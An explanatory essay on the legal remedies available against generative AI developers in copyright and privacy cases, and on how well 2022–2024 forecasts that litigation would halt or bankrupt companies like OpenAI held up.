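# How Well Predictions That Litigation Would Cripple Generative AI Held Up

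## How a lawsuit could stop an AI developer

Generative AI produces text, images, music or code after learning patterns from very many examples, most of them works made by people. Developers gathered a large share of these works without asking the owners, and lawsuits followed. Samuelson (2024), in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, counted 16 copyright-related suits in the United States in February 2024. By the second half of 2025, Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* put the number above forty. Between 2022 and 2024, journalists, investors, critics and AI companies warned that such suits, together with complaints about personal data, might halt or bankrupt the leading developers. None of those developers had shut down by December 2026.

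"Cripple" can mean several things in these forecasts. A *halt* means that a court or regulator orders a product or model offline, everywhere or in one country. *Bankruptcy* means that a developer's liability exceeds what it can pay, so the same judgment might ruin a start-up but cost a large company only a few weeks' revenue. *Constraint* means that development continues but becomes slower, more expensive or narrower, because the developer has to buy licences, drop a source of data, filter its product's output or retrain a model. The law produces each outcome in a different way, and a forecast of bankruptcy can be wrong even if litigation does constrain developers.

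### What a plaintiff can attack

US copyright law gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, of which the right to reproduce it matters most here. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* explains that training a model requires reproducing works. A language model starts as a set of numbers, called weights, with random values. The training software feeds it a passage, such as a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model estimates each next word from the words before it. The software compares each estimate with the word Jane Austen used and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this process over an enormous number of passages, so the developer needs copies of those passages on its own machines.

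A plaintiff can attack the acquisition of the works, the training itself, or output that repeats them.

Developers start copying works when they acquire them. They download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and build filtered subsets, and each step makes copies. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. The source also matters, since some developers took books from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated copies.

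In training, the developer copies the collection again to fast storage and loads it in batches. Some of these copies may be too short-lived to count as copies in law. Whether the finished weights also contain copies is a harder question, and it matters because a court can order a model destroyed if it contains them. The Copyright Office gives the example of an image model that produces a near-duplicate of a portrait from its training data when a user types the name Ann Graham Lotz. The portrait must be in the weights in some form, and the Office concludes that copying such weights may infringe. Early rulings differed. In a suit by authors against Meta, the judge called the idea that Meta's Llama models were themselves infringing works "nonsensical", though those authors had not alleged that Llama could reproduce their books. In a suit by artists against Stability AI, an image-model company,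 the judge let a similar claim proceed.

Output infringes most clearly when it repeats a work word for word or nearly so, which is known as regurgitation. Products that fetch web pages to answer a question raise a related problem because they copy the fetched text as they run.

A court can find that a developer infringed copyright in one act but not in another. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made fair use of books in training but had infringed copyright by downloading pirated copies to stock a permanent library. Acquiring training data unlawfully does not automatically make the model unlawful. Samuelson noted in 2024 that courts had been unwilling to hold a later product unlawful merely because an earlier, preparatory copy was.

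### Fair use

Once a plaintiff has shown copying, the developer's chief defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The developer has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copier did something new with the work, and whether it did so for profit. They favour a *transformative* use, one with a new purpose or character. The Supreme Court's leading decision, from 1994, concerned a rap parody that commented on the pop song it borrowed from.
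2. The nature of the work. A novel or a song enjoys stronger protection than an instruction manual.
3. The amount taken. Copying a whole work counts against the copier, unless the new purpose reasonably requires all of it.
4. The effect on the market. Judges ask whether the use takes sales or licence fees that belong to the owner.

A new theory under the fourth fair use factor, *market dilution*, holds that a flood of AI-made works harms the market for human works even if none of them copies anything. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the authors' case against Meta, thought plaintiffs with evidence of dilution would probably win the factor decisively. Alsup called the theory "science fiction" at a hearing. The theory would be a problem for developers because filters that block regurgitation would not prevent dilution.

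A successful fair use defence ends the claim because fair use is not infringement, so there is nothing to remedy. The discussion below therefore assumes that a court has found at least one of the developer's acts infringing.

### How the money adds up

The remedies chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) lets a copyright owner choose between two kinds of award. The first is the owner's actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement. The second is *statutory damages*, an amount per work within a range set by law, for which the owner need not prove any loss. The range is $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect a violation. Within those limits the award need only be "just", and either side can insist that a jury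 set it.

The resulting exposure is a simple product:

exposure = number of works × award per work

Suppose a start-up copies 2,000 novels without permission and loses in court. At $750 a novel, it owes $1.5 million. At $30,000 it owes $60 million, and at $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement, it owes $300 million. Damages for the same copying can therefore vary by a factor of 200, and they need not depend on how much the novelists were harmed.

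The definition of a "work" therefore matters as much as the size of the award. One infringer owes one award per work, however many copies it made. All the parts of a compilation count as a single work, so copying an anthology of forty stories leads to one award rather than forty. The owner must also have registered the copyright before the infringement began, and Samuelson expected that condition to exclude most of the authors and artists in the early class suits. The condition was less of an obstacle for The New York Times, Concord Music and the picture agency Getty Images, which register their works regularly.

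Even with those limits, the totals can be very large. The news publishers suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claim infringement of 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If each work qualified for a separate award, the minimum would be $8.1 billion and the wilful maximum $1.62 trillion. The maximum has no practical meaning because no company could pay it. The minimum is more troubling for a defendant, because a judge who thinks it excessive has little room to go below $750 a work.

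Another provision penalises the removal of copyright notices and similar labels at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, even if the work is unregistered. Programmers suing over Copilot, a coding tool from GitHub and OpenAI, used it to calculate damages of $9 billion, counting three violations for each of 1.2 million users at $2,500 per violation. Samuelson doubted that such claims would succeed, and all three judges who had considered them by February 2024 had dismissed them, in some cases allowing the plaintiffs to try again.

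Samuelson judged that the damages sought on the main copyright claims could bankrupt most generative AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. In the same article, Samuelson called very large awards hard to justify where the actual loss might be tiny. Both points are fair, and the amount a company pays would depend on juries and settlements.

### From complaint to appeal

Federal lawsuits have no fixed timetable, and the AI cases have moved at very different speeds. The defendant usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint as legally inadequate, and a ruling takes some months. The writers who sued Meta in 2023 had one by November of that year. The parties then exchange documents and question witnesses, which commonly takes a year or more.

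Some suits are *class actions*, in which a few people sue on behalf of many in the same position. A judge must first certify the group, which took eleven months from filing in the authors' suit against Anthropic. Certification raises the first term of the exposure formula from a handful of books to every eligible book in the class, so a single ruling can make a modest case dangerous. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, limited its proposed class against OpenAI to authors who had registered in time.

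Either side may also ask for *summary judgment*, a decision without trial where the key facts are not in dispute. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the judges ruled about three months after the requests were made in March 2025. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the judge had still not ruled on summary judgment by 2 November 2026.

The case with the longest record is the one that Thomson Reuters, owner of the legal database Westlaw, brought against the legal-search start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused summary judgment in 2023 because the facts were in dispute. A trial was due in August 2024, but Bibas reopened the question instead. He granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment on 11 February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Thomson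 Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, lists Ross's opening brief in September 2025 and oral argument on 11 June 2026, sixteen months after the ruling under appeal. The appeals court has since ruled against Ross, which Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* describes as defunct.

A settlement can end the case at any point, though in a class action the judge must approve the terms. Anthropic's reported $1.5 billion settlement came within months of the June 2025 ruling, before any appeals court had ruled. Once a class exists and a jury might set the award, defendants have reason to settle even if they expect to win on appeal. Defendants with a strong case on training and no pirated library have more reason to wait, partly because the models at issue would probably be replaced well before a six-year case ended.

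### Orders that take a model offline

To halt a product, a copyright plaintiff needs an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) or a destruction order. An award of money alone does not require the developer to withdraw the product.

The U.S. Code allows judges to grant temporary and final injunctions on terms they consider reasonable. Until 2006, a copyright owner who proved infringement could generally expect an injunction, because courts presumed that the harm was irreparable. Jenner & Block's *Copyright Injunctions After eBay* traces the change to the Supreme Court's decision in eBay v. MercExchange, a patent case that several appeals courts have extended to copyright. The plaintiff must now show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money cannot adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would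 not harm the public interest.

Each condition is hard to meet against a large AI developer. Copyright owners who sell training licences have already set a price for that use, which suggests that money can compensate them. A shutdown would harm the developer far more than continued use harms any single owner, and it would also harm millions of users who have no part in the dispute. In a survey of copyright rulings since eBay, Samuelson found that judges had refused injunctions on such grounds, including the effect on the defendant's business and on third parties. Injunctions remained common against simple piracy.

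The quickest way to halt an AI developer is a preliminary injunction, which a copyright owner can seek before judgment. Concord and other music publishers sought one over Claude. Judge Eumi Lee refused it on 25 March 2025, partly because its scope and terms were too vague. Li concludes in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* that the obstacle to such orders is legal rather than technical, because nobody has yet defined terms that a court could supervise.

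Destruction orders in copyright cases predate generative AI. A record label that defeats a counterfeiter can ask the judge to destroy the pirated discs and the master used to press them. The statute covers infringing copies and any "articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced, and The New York Times relied on this wording when it asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model trained on its work. Judges may also impound such items while a case is pending. But they don't have to order destruction, because the statute uses the word "may" and Congress deliberately gave them the alternative of any other "reasonable disposition".

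Scholars give different conditions for ordering a model destroyed. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) applies the same four-part test as for an injunction. A law professor writing in The Conversation gives a stricter rule, under which destruction must not prevent lawful activities and must be the only remedy that could stop the infringement. A general-purpose chatbot would probably survive either test, because most of its uses don't infringe and its developer could offer to filter output or retrain without the plaintiff's works. Retraining is expensive, but it would constrain the developer rather than stop it. A narrow model built almost wholly on one owner's material is at greater risk.

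No court had ruled on a request to delete a model when Wilf-Townsend wrote. Such a request can still raise the cost of settling, because it can turn a small claim into one that threatens the whole company.

### Data protection

Data-protection law covers information about people, regardless of who wrote it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including what that person has posted publicly. A company needs a legal ground to use such information, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and people can ask the company to correct or erase what it holds. Training on text from the open web uses a great deal of personal information, and a developer cannot easily remove one person's information from a trained model.

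National regulators can enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation without a plaintiff, a jury or proof of loss. They can order a company to change its practices, erase data, or stop processing personal data temporarily or permanently. They can also fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because of that limit, a single fine is very unlikely to bankrupt a large company. An order to stop processing is a more serious threat, because a chatbot cannot operate without processing its users' data.

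The United States has no comprehensive privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, acts against deceptive practices and breaches of narrower laws, such as the one on children's data. Since 2019 it has also ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy known as *algorithmic disgorgement*. The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' information to target political advertising. Later orders covered the photo app Everalbum, a weight-loss app for children and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face-recognition system.

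These orders generally cover any model derived "in whole or in part" from the data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Applied literally, the rule would require deleting an entire large language model even if only a small fraction of its training data was unlawful. The FTC has so far used it on specialised tools that got much or all of their value from the unlawful data. No court has tested the orders, because companies have accepted them in settlements. In 2023 the FTC required Amazon only to stop using deleted recordings of children's voices to improve its models, and did not require it to delete existing models.

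Private plaintiffs are in a weaker position in privacy cases than in copyright cases, because judges are reluctant to assign a monetary value to lost privacy and often doubt that the plaintiff has suffered an injury that gives them standing to sue. Regulators are therefore more likely to halt a chatbot over privacy, but a national regulator can force it offline only in its own country.

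## Forecasts that copyright suits would stop generative AI, 2022 to 2024

The first copyright suits over generative AI concerned code and pictures. In November 2022 two anonymous plaintiffs sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the companies had trained Copilot on code from GitHub in breach of the code's open-source licences. In January 2023 three artists sued Stability AI, the image-generator company Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt, according to *Artists and writers sue big tech companies over copyright infringement*. Getty Images also sued Stability AI that year, over about 12 million photographs.

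The plaintiffs mainly warned that generative AI would ruin them. Ivanova (2023), in *What if OpenAI trained ChatGPT with illegal data scraping?*, quoted the artists' lawyers, who called image generators a "parasite" that would do artists irreparable harm if it spread. Commentators made most of the forecasts that the developers would be ruined, including one of the bluntest, which appeared within weeks of the artists' suit.

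Jason Calacanis, a technology investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, predicted in February 2023 that copyright suits would stop products such as ChatGPT that use other people's content without a licence. "I predict this is going to get stopped dead in its tracks," he said, according to the transcript on All-In Predictions (2025), a website that collects and grades the hosts' forecasts. He compared these products with the file-sharing service Napster and with YouTube in its early years. In another episode that year he predicted that companies making such products would be "sued into oblivion".

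Calacanis gave no deadline or probability in either episode, and he said "going to" rather than "could". He first predicted a halt. His second forecast is less clear, since "oblivion" could mean bankruptcy or just a crushing number of suits. All-In Predictions restates it as a forecast of "potentially existential litigation", which is a much weaker claim because a company can survive such litigation.

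### August 2023: "wipe ChatGPT and start over"

The best-known version of the shutdown forecast began as an explanation of the law in a news story. On 16 August 2023, four months before The New York Times sued OpenAI, Allyn (2023) reported in *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that the newspaper's lawyers were considering a suit. Weeks of licensing talks between the two had turned contentious. Allyn explained that a judge who found illegal copying "could order the company to destroy ChatGPT's dataset", forcing OpenAI to rebuild it from authorised work.

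Before that could happen, the Times had to sue, OpenAI's fair use defence had to fail, and a judge had to choose a remedy that the statute permits but does not require. Allyn did not estimate how likely any of these steps was. The story also included a separate warning from Daniel Gervais, who co-directs the intellectual property programme at Vanderbilt University, that the maximum award multiplied by millions of works gives a number "potentially fatal for a company". Gervais expected the danger to last several years unless the companies negotiated a solution.

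Other outlets soon repeated the scenario in stronger terms. The headline of Ars Technica's *Potential NYT lawsuit could force OpenAI to wipe ChatGPT* (2023) named the product instead of the dataset. If OpenAI deleted the copied texts, the existing model could keep running, although OpenAI could not train a successor on them. The Ars Technica story also attributed the destruction scenario to experts. In the NPR story, the scenario was Allyn's own explanation, and the only quoted expert had spoken about damages.

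By 18 August, with no suit yet filed, BGR's *OpenAI may have to wipe ChatGPT and start over* (2023) had dropped the lawsuit from its headline. BGR, a technology news site, credited NPR by way of Ars Technica. In two days, a conditional remark about training data had become a statement about the survival of the product. Ivanova, writing in Fortune on 17 August, stayed closer to the law, describing what this section calls a constraint: a successful suit could force OpenAI to retrain ChatGPT "at great expense".

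Ars Technica itself added that a win for the Times could lead to a large number of similar claims. That matters for forecasts of bankruptcy because a developer might be able to pay one newspaper but not every owner of the works in its training data.

### What investors and companies said about their own peril

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, used the strongest wording from inside the industry. On 30 October 2023, it responded to the US Copyright Office's request for public comments on AI. The firm's "bottom line" in *Comments of a16z* (2023) was that the cost of actual or potential copyright liability "will either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models.

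The firm argued that a language model needs nearly the entire written record, most of which is in copyright. It said there are billions of these works, and for many of them nobody can identify the owner. Any scheme that paid each owner more than a negligible sum would therefore cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". Investors had already put in billions on the understanding that the law allowed this kind of copying. If the law did not allow it, the firm expected the United States to lose its lead to China.

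The firm showed no calculation for the royalty figure, but paying $10 a year for each of two billion works would come to $20 billion, which is the same order of magnitude. The weak point is the assumption that a court or Congress would require a separate payment for every blog post and customer review. Damages in a lawsuit aren't calculated for every work in this way because of the registration requirement.

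The phrase "kill or significantly hamper" also makes the forecast easy to fulfil, since litigation would only have to make development slower or more expensive. In the same filing, Andreessen Horowitz weakened the "kill" part by conceding that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to afford licences. Its full prediction was that start-ups would be unable to compete and that the largest companies would survive with fewer rivals.

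Journalists nevertheless quoted the sentence as evidence of danger to the whole industry. The New Republic's *Silicon Valley's Big A.I. Dreams Are Headed for a Copyright Crash*, from autumn 2023, said copyright questions threatened to bring the industry "to a grinding halt", relying largely on the investors' filing, whose reasoning it dismissed as a plea for mercy. Reuters quoted the same sentence in January 2024, and a Los Angeles Times columnist summarised the filing as a claim that AI companies would go broke if they had to pay. So several warnings that seem separate trace back to one party with a financial interest in the outcome.

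OpenAI's best-known statement is more limited than its reputation suggests. In written evidence dated 5 December 2023, the company told a UK House of Lords committee inquiry into large language models that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It explained that copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, and that a model trained only on century-old books and drawings would not meet people's needs.

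Press reports in January 2024 changed OpenAI's wording. The Ars Technica headline *OpenAI says it's impossible to create useful AI models without copyrighted material* (2024) added the word "useful", which OpenAI had not used in that sentence. Some later writers attributed the remark to its chief executive, Sam Altman, rather than to the written evidence.

The word "copyrighted" causes a more important confusion. Licensed newspaper articles are still copyrighted, so a developer that paid for every text in its training data would still depend on copyrighted materials. The statement can therefore be true even if lawsuits never threaten anyone. OpenAI listed licensed material among its three sources of data, mentioned its agreement with the Associated Press and expected more such partnerships. It also maintained that copyright law does not forbid training. It did not predict that it would close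 if it lost, and it did not ask the committee for an exemption.

Industry groups went further than OpenAI. ITIF's *The New York Times’ Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI Threatens the Future* (2024), published on 16 January by a technology-policy think tank, denied that ChatGPT competes with the Times as a source of news. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, warned of a "litigation iceberg" that could sink the technology, and wrote that an award of billions of dollars could stifle the whole industry. It also considered the legal theory behind the Times's suit a failed one. Both positions can hold only if a weak claim can still do great damage, and NetChoice pointed to legal fees, settlement costs and the newspaper's request for a jury.

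### After The New York Times sued

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Bergen (2023) reported for Bloomberg that the newspaper alleged billions of dollars in damages but did not specify an amount. Forecasts multiplied over the next seven weeks.

Axios' *Copyright law is AI's 2024 battlefield* (2024) and Reuters' *How copyright law could threaten the AI industry in 2024* (2024), both published on 2 January, made forecasts for that year. Axios expected that 2024 could bring significant rulings that would "alter the progress of AI innovation", which could mean speeding it up or slowing it down. The threat in the Reuters headline came from technology companies, who warned of "giant roadblocks". The reporter noted that judges had so far been sceptical of claims about the models' output and had not yet addressed the larger question of training. The nearest test was the case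 against Ross brought by Thomson Reuters, which Reuters disclosed is its parent company.

Lawyers and technology writers thought the Times had a better case than earlier plaintiffs because it could show ChatGPT's model repeating its articles. Lawtrades' *Breaking Open AI*, a newsletter for lawyers, said the suit might be the most serious threat yet to OpenAI and Microsoft's AI business. It drew on an analysis by Cecilia Ziniti, a former Amazon lawyer, who expected that OpenAI would have to change its practices substantially and litigate at length over how the technology works. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft may be in trouble* reported that experts believed the Times could win and foresaw a "major shake-up" if it did. The article also raised a problem with the evidence. The Times had obtained its examples by feeding the openings of articles to the model through the interface for software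 developers, where the model simply continues a text, and ordinary users of the chatbot don't do this.

In a 12 January column for the Los Angeles Times, *The AI industry has a battle-tested plan to keep using our content* (2024), the journalist Brian Merchant wrote that copyright "threatens to bring the fledgling industry back to earth" and reported that technology companies now called the suits an existential threat. Merchant did not believe them, and thought Google, Microsoft and even OpenAI could afford to pay. The column was mainly about how they would lobby to avoid paying. The headline's prediction, that the companies would keep using the content, is close to the opposite of a shutdown.

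In *The desperate race to save Generative AI*, an essay from early January 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that large language models "aren't going anywhere", even if some of the companies that sell them went out of business. Free models were already available for anyone to download, and many people knew how to build more. He also called OpenAI's warning to the House of Lords an empty threat. Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, is nonetheless often counted among those who expected copyright to finish the industry, and the essay's subtitle does include the phrase "could sink their business".

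Marcus also objected that OpenAI had offered a false choice between free use of everything and no generative AI at all. Companies could pay for licences, as Netflix and Spotify do, and OpenAI was already negotiating some. But he still thought a damages award could bankrupt a company selling generative AI, and that computing costs or unreliable products might put OpenAI out of business first. His forecast was conditional and undated, and it concerned particular firms.

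#### The $450 billion estimate

In *How copyright lawsuits could kill OpenAI* (Vox, 18 January 2024), Estes wrote that OpenAI had a lot to lose, "perhaps its very existence". As evidence of the scale, Estes cited the most quoted number of the period, an unattributed estimate that the Times might seek $450 billion.

The Times had not asked for that sum. The estimate multiplied the articles potentially involved by an amount for each one, and it matches the exposure formula exactly if OpenAI had copied three million articles and a jury awarded the wilful maximum for every one of them:

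3,000,000 × $150,000 = $450 billion

Damages for the same three million articles would be $90 billion at the ordinary maximum and $2.25 billion at the minimum. OpenAI was then seeking a valuation of as much as $100 billion, according to Estes. The $450 billion maximum for willful infringement would have been several times that valuation and would have ruined the company. The minimum would have been a heavy loss, but investors could probably have covered it. Gaps in registration, or a ruling that each daily edition is one work, would lower the total further.

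Most of the article is more cautious than its headline. Estes gave about as much space to cases that favoured technology companies as to the danger facing OpenAI, and expected a ruling to take years. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Estes that the financial risk of losing was "massive", but thought the precedent that best fitted the case was one the technology company had won.

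#### "Extinction"

*Generative AI faces existential crisis over copyright concerns*, an article on the European technology news site Techzine, qualified its headline by describing an existential crisis for generative AI "in its current form". A developer that licensed its data and retrained its models would have changed that form without going out of business.

The Verge published the most dramatic headline, *How AI copyright lawsuits could make the whole industry go extinct*, on 15 February (Patel, 2024). The article introduced a podcast conversation between Patel and Sarah Jeong, an editor at The Verge and, like Patel, a former lawyer. Jeong used the phrase "extinction level event". She had noticed that lawyers took the danger seriously while chief executives did not, and Patel explained that the executives saw a problem they could solve with money.

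Jeong based the legal argument on the Supreme Court's May 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation. Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the Court rejected a fair use defence because both images were for magazines that wanted a picture of Prince. Jeong thought the ruling gave unusual weight to the market for the original work, where OpenAI's position looked weakest.

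In the transcript of The Verge's podcast, neither Jeong nor Patel forecast the extinction of generative AI when they discussed how the Times case would end. Jeong's worst case was a change that made copyright law unworkable, rather than a permanent ban on generative AI. Patel predicted that if the Times won an early victory, OpenAI would pay whatever it took to settle. Other copyright owners would then demand money too, until the models might become too costly to run. That could lead to extinction if the settlements were expensive enough. Patel also compared fair use rulings to a coin flip, but only to convey how unpredictable they are, so the comparison should not be recorded as a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

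After the Times sued, Calacanis put the chance that OpenAI would "lose it hard", with injunctions, at perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, according to the transcript of All-In Predictions. He thought a negotiated settlement might require the sellers of language models to give half to two-thirds of their revenue to the owners of the content. A year earlier he had told listeners that litigation was going to stop the technology. The later forecast concerns a single suit, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but his confidence in a forced halt had clearly fallen a long way. A royalty of that size would have severely constrained the companies, but it assumes they would still be earning revenue.

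Dire warnings continued after 2024. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) carried an NPR report that repeated the August 2023 scenario in nearly the same words and added that it would be "a drastic outcome". In September 2026, when both sides asked for summary judgment, Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) still said a win for the Times "could wreak havoc" on the industry's business models.

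### Forecasters who expected generative AI to survive

Some specialists rejected the idea that copyright suits would stop generative AI. In BNN Bloomberg's *AI Firms Face Growing List of Lawsuits. Here’s What to Watch*, published by May 2024, Justin Hughes, who studies copyright at Loyola Law School, called it "totally false" that copyright could bring the technology to a halt and predicted that it "will neither wound nor kill generative AI". This forecast is bolder than a prediction of survival, because a single expensive judgment or settlement could prove it wrong. Hughes also hoped that balanced policy and regulation would help decide the future of AI.

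In January 2024 João Marinotti, a law professor, wrote in The Conversation that it was "extremely unlikely" that any judge would order the destruction of ChatGPT, as the Times had requested. Marinotti thought three other outcomes were more likely: the parties could settle, OpenAI could win on fair use, or OpenAI could lose and still keep its models. In the third case, a judge would order OpenAI to stop infringing, and the company would comply by filtering or retraining, because a company worth $100 billion has far more reason to obey than a counterfeiter working out of a warehouse.

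This reasoning responds directly to the August 2023 scenario because it includes the steps that Ars Technica and BGR left out. In The Conversation's article, Marinotti still thought it was only a matter of time before a court used copyright law to destroy some AI model or dataset, and he advised developers to take note. The article's forecast about ChatGPT covers only destruction orders, not whether damages could bankrupt OpenAI.

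In a recorded discussion titled *New York Times Sues Microsoft & OpenAI Over Copyright*, an analyst at the Futurum Group, a technology research firm, complained about "really dumb punditry that this could be the end of AI". The analyst expected the case to set an important precedent and lead to attribution and payment for publishers, and expected AI development to continue. The Illusion of More, a blog on copyright, found it hard not to dismiss The Verge's headline.

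The fullest case that generative AI would survive the lawsuits was *Why Copyright Won’t Kill AI*, published in July 2024 by Plagiarism Today, a website about plagiarism and copyright. It began with the worst outcome for the companies, a final ruling that bars all training on copyrighted work without permission. It predicted that ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and most other popular models would then go offline, and would return later, trained on licensed and public-domain data, but more expensive and less useful.

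Alternatives to unlicensed training already existed. Adobe and Nvidia had launched systems trained on licensed content. OpenAI had signed deals with The Atlantic, Axel Springer, Time and the Associated Press, and Google had licensed Reddit's millions of pages. Because a few large sites hold so much of the internet's text, Plagiarism Today expected that "a few strategic deals" would give developers what they needed. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that deals with large owners were irrelevant because they covered only a small part of the text a model requires. Much of the disagreement about shutdown depends on how much text a good model needs. A ban on unlicensed training would be close to fatal if a model needs almost everything on the web, but would mainly add licensing costs if a large and varied sample is enough.

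Plagiarism Today considered other threats more serious than copyright. Microsoft charged $10 a month for Copilot and reportedly lost about $20 a month on each user. Developers might run out of human writing to train on, and models trained on the output of other models might get worse. If US law did become prohibitive, development might move to China and other countries where copyright is hard to enforce. Although Plagiarism Today dissented from the forecasts, it accepted a temporary halt, which is a worse outcome than some articles with "existential" headlines described.

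### How firm the forecasts were

The table sorts the forecasts by the kinds of harm defined earlier: a halt, a bankruptcy or a constraint. Where a forecast's text makes a weaker claim than its headline, the table uses the text.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Kind of harm | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Calacanis, on All-In Predictions | Generative AI stops "dead in its tracks" | Halt | "going to" |
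| 2023 | Calacanis, on All-In Predictions | Developers "sued into oblivion" | Bankruptcy, or unclear | "going to" |
| Aug 2023 | Allyn | A judge orders OpenAI to destroy its dataset | Constraint, or temporary halt | "could" |
| Aug 2023 | Gervais, in Allyn | Damages reach a fatal level | Bankruptcy | "potentially" |
| Oct 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz | Liability kills or hampers development | Any of the three | "will", if liability arises |
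| Autumn 2023 | The New Republic | Copyright brings AI to a "grinding halt" | Halt | "threaten" |
| Jan 2024 | Reuters | Suits create "giant roadblocks" | Constraint | "could", in 2024 |
| Jan 2024 | Marcus | Some sellers fail, models survive | Bankruptcy of some firms | "could" |
| Jan 2024 | Estes | OpenAI loses "perhaps its very existence" | Bankruptcy | "could" |
| Early 2024 | Techzine | Crisis for AI "in its current form" | Constraint | "pose" |
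| Feb 2024 | Jeong, on The Verge's podcast | "Extinction level event" for AI companies | Bankruptcy or halt | "potential" |
| After Dec 2023 | Calacanis, on All-In Predictions | OpenAI loses badly, with injunctions | Halt or constraint | 5 or 10% |
| Jan 2024 | Marinotti, in The Conversation | No order to destroy ChatGPT | None from this remedy | "extremely unlikely" to be ordered |
| By May 2024 | Hughes, in BNN Bloomberg | Copyright neither wounds nor kills AI | None | "will" |
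| Jul 2024 | Plagiarism Today | AI survives a total defeat in court | Temporary halt, then constraint | "wouldn't kill it" |

Of these forecasters, only Calacanis gave a numerical probability, and only Reuters and Axios named a year. The journalists almost always wrote "could", which makes their forecasts nearly impossible to refute, because a court could have ordered OpenAI to delete its data even if none ever did. Most of the alarming forecasts assumed that the developers would lose on fair use and then described the worst remedy available. They left out the chance of a loss and the chance that a judge or jury would impose that remedy rather than a milder one. Forecasting platforms gave explicit probabilities for some of these questions.

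### What each side gained from high stakes

Developers and their investors used warnings of collapse as policy arguments. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the Copyright Office to treat training as fair use and to oppose any law requiring collective licences, under which developers would pay into a common fund for copyright owners. Officials might hesitate to recommend such a law if they thought it would destroy the industry and bring victory for China. The warning was less obviously useful in court at the fair use stage, because none of the four factors concerns whether the copier could stay in business if it had to pay. It bears more directly on injunctions, where judges weigh hardship and the public interest.

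Copyright owners could also quote the warning against the companies, as evidence that a licence was worth a great deal. In the Los Angeles Times, Merchant observed that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI were emphasising the value of copyrighted works while arguing that developers should not have to pay for them. Marcus told Merchant that using so much data was "existential" for the companies, and concluded that they should buy it.

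The prospect of a large award improved the settlement terms that copyright owners could get. OpenAI had offered some news publishers as little as $1 million to $5 million for their articles, according to a report that Estes cited. That looked small once a publisher could plausibly threaten billions in damages and the deletion of a model. EFF, which favours the developers' side on fair use, thought it a good bet that the suits were "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". The owners' public statements fit that reading, because they sought payments that depended on developers staying in business. The Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that licences might be expensive, and should be, given how much of a model's value comes from professional writing. The Times's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, asked for "fair value exchange" for past and future use.

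Jeong disagreed that money would settle every suit. On The Verge's podcast, Jeong described writers, artists and publishers who had watched technology companies erode their income for years and felt they had little left to lose. People in that position may prefer a trial to a settlement. The objection is reasonable, but it applies better to individual authors than to a newspaper company that had been negotiating with OpenAI before it sued.

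Trade groups on the companies' side were still making this claim in 2025, when they urged an appeals court to undo the certification of the authors' class against Anthropic. They warned that a case with up to seven million claimants could "financially ruin" the AI industry, according to *Copyright class actions could financially ruin AI industry, trade groups say*.

### The precedents each camp chose

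Forecasters who expected a shutdown usually cited Napster, which let people share music files for free. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Napster was liable for its users' copying. Injunctions forced the service offline that year, and it later went bankrupt. Grokster, another file-sharing company, won in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court, which decided that anyone who markets a tool specifically for infringement is liable for what its users do with it. Patel said the rulings of that era "made entire companies disappear" and stressed that nobody could have predicted the rule in Grokster's case.

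Copyright owners have a more direct claim against an AI developer than they had against Napster, but a weaker case for shutting down its product. Napster's users made the copies and the company only helped them, whereas an AI developer copies the works itself. But Napster existed to exchange files, most of them infringing, so a judge who stopped the infringement also shut down the business, while a chatbot has many uses that don't infringe.

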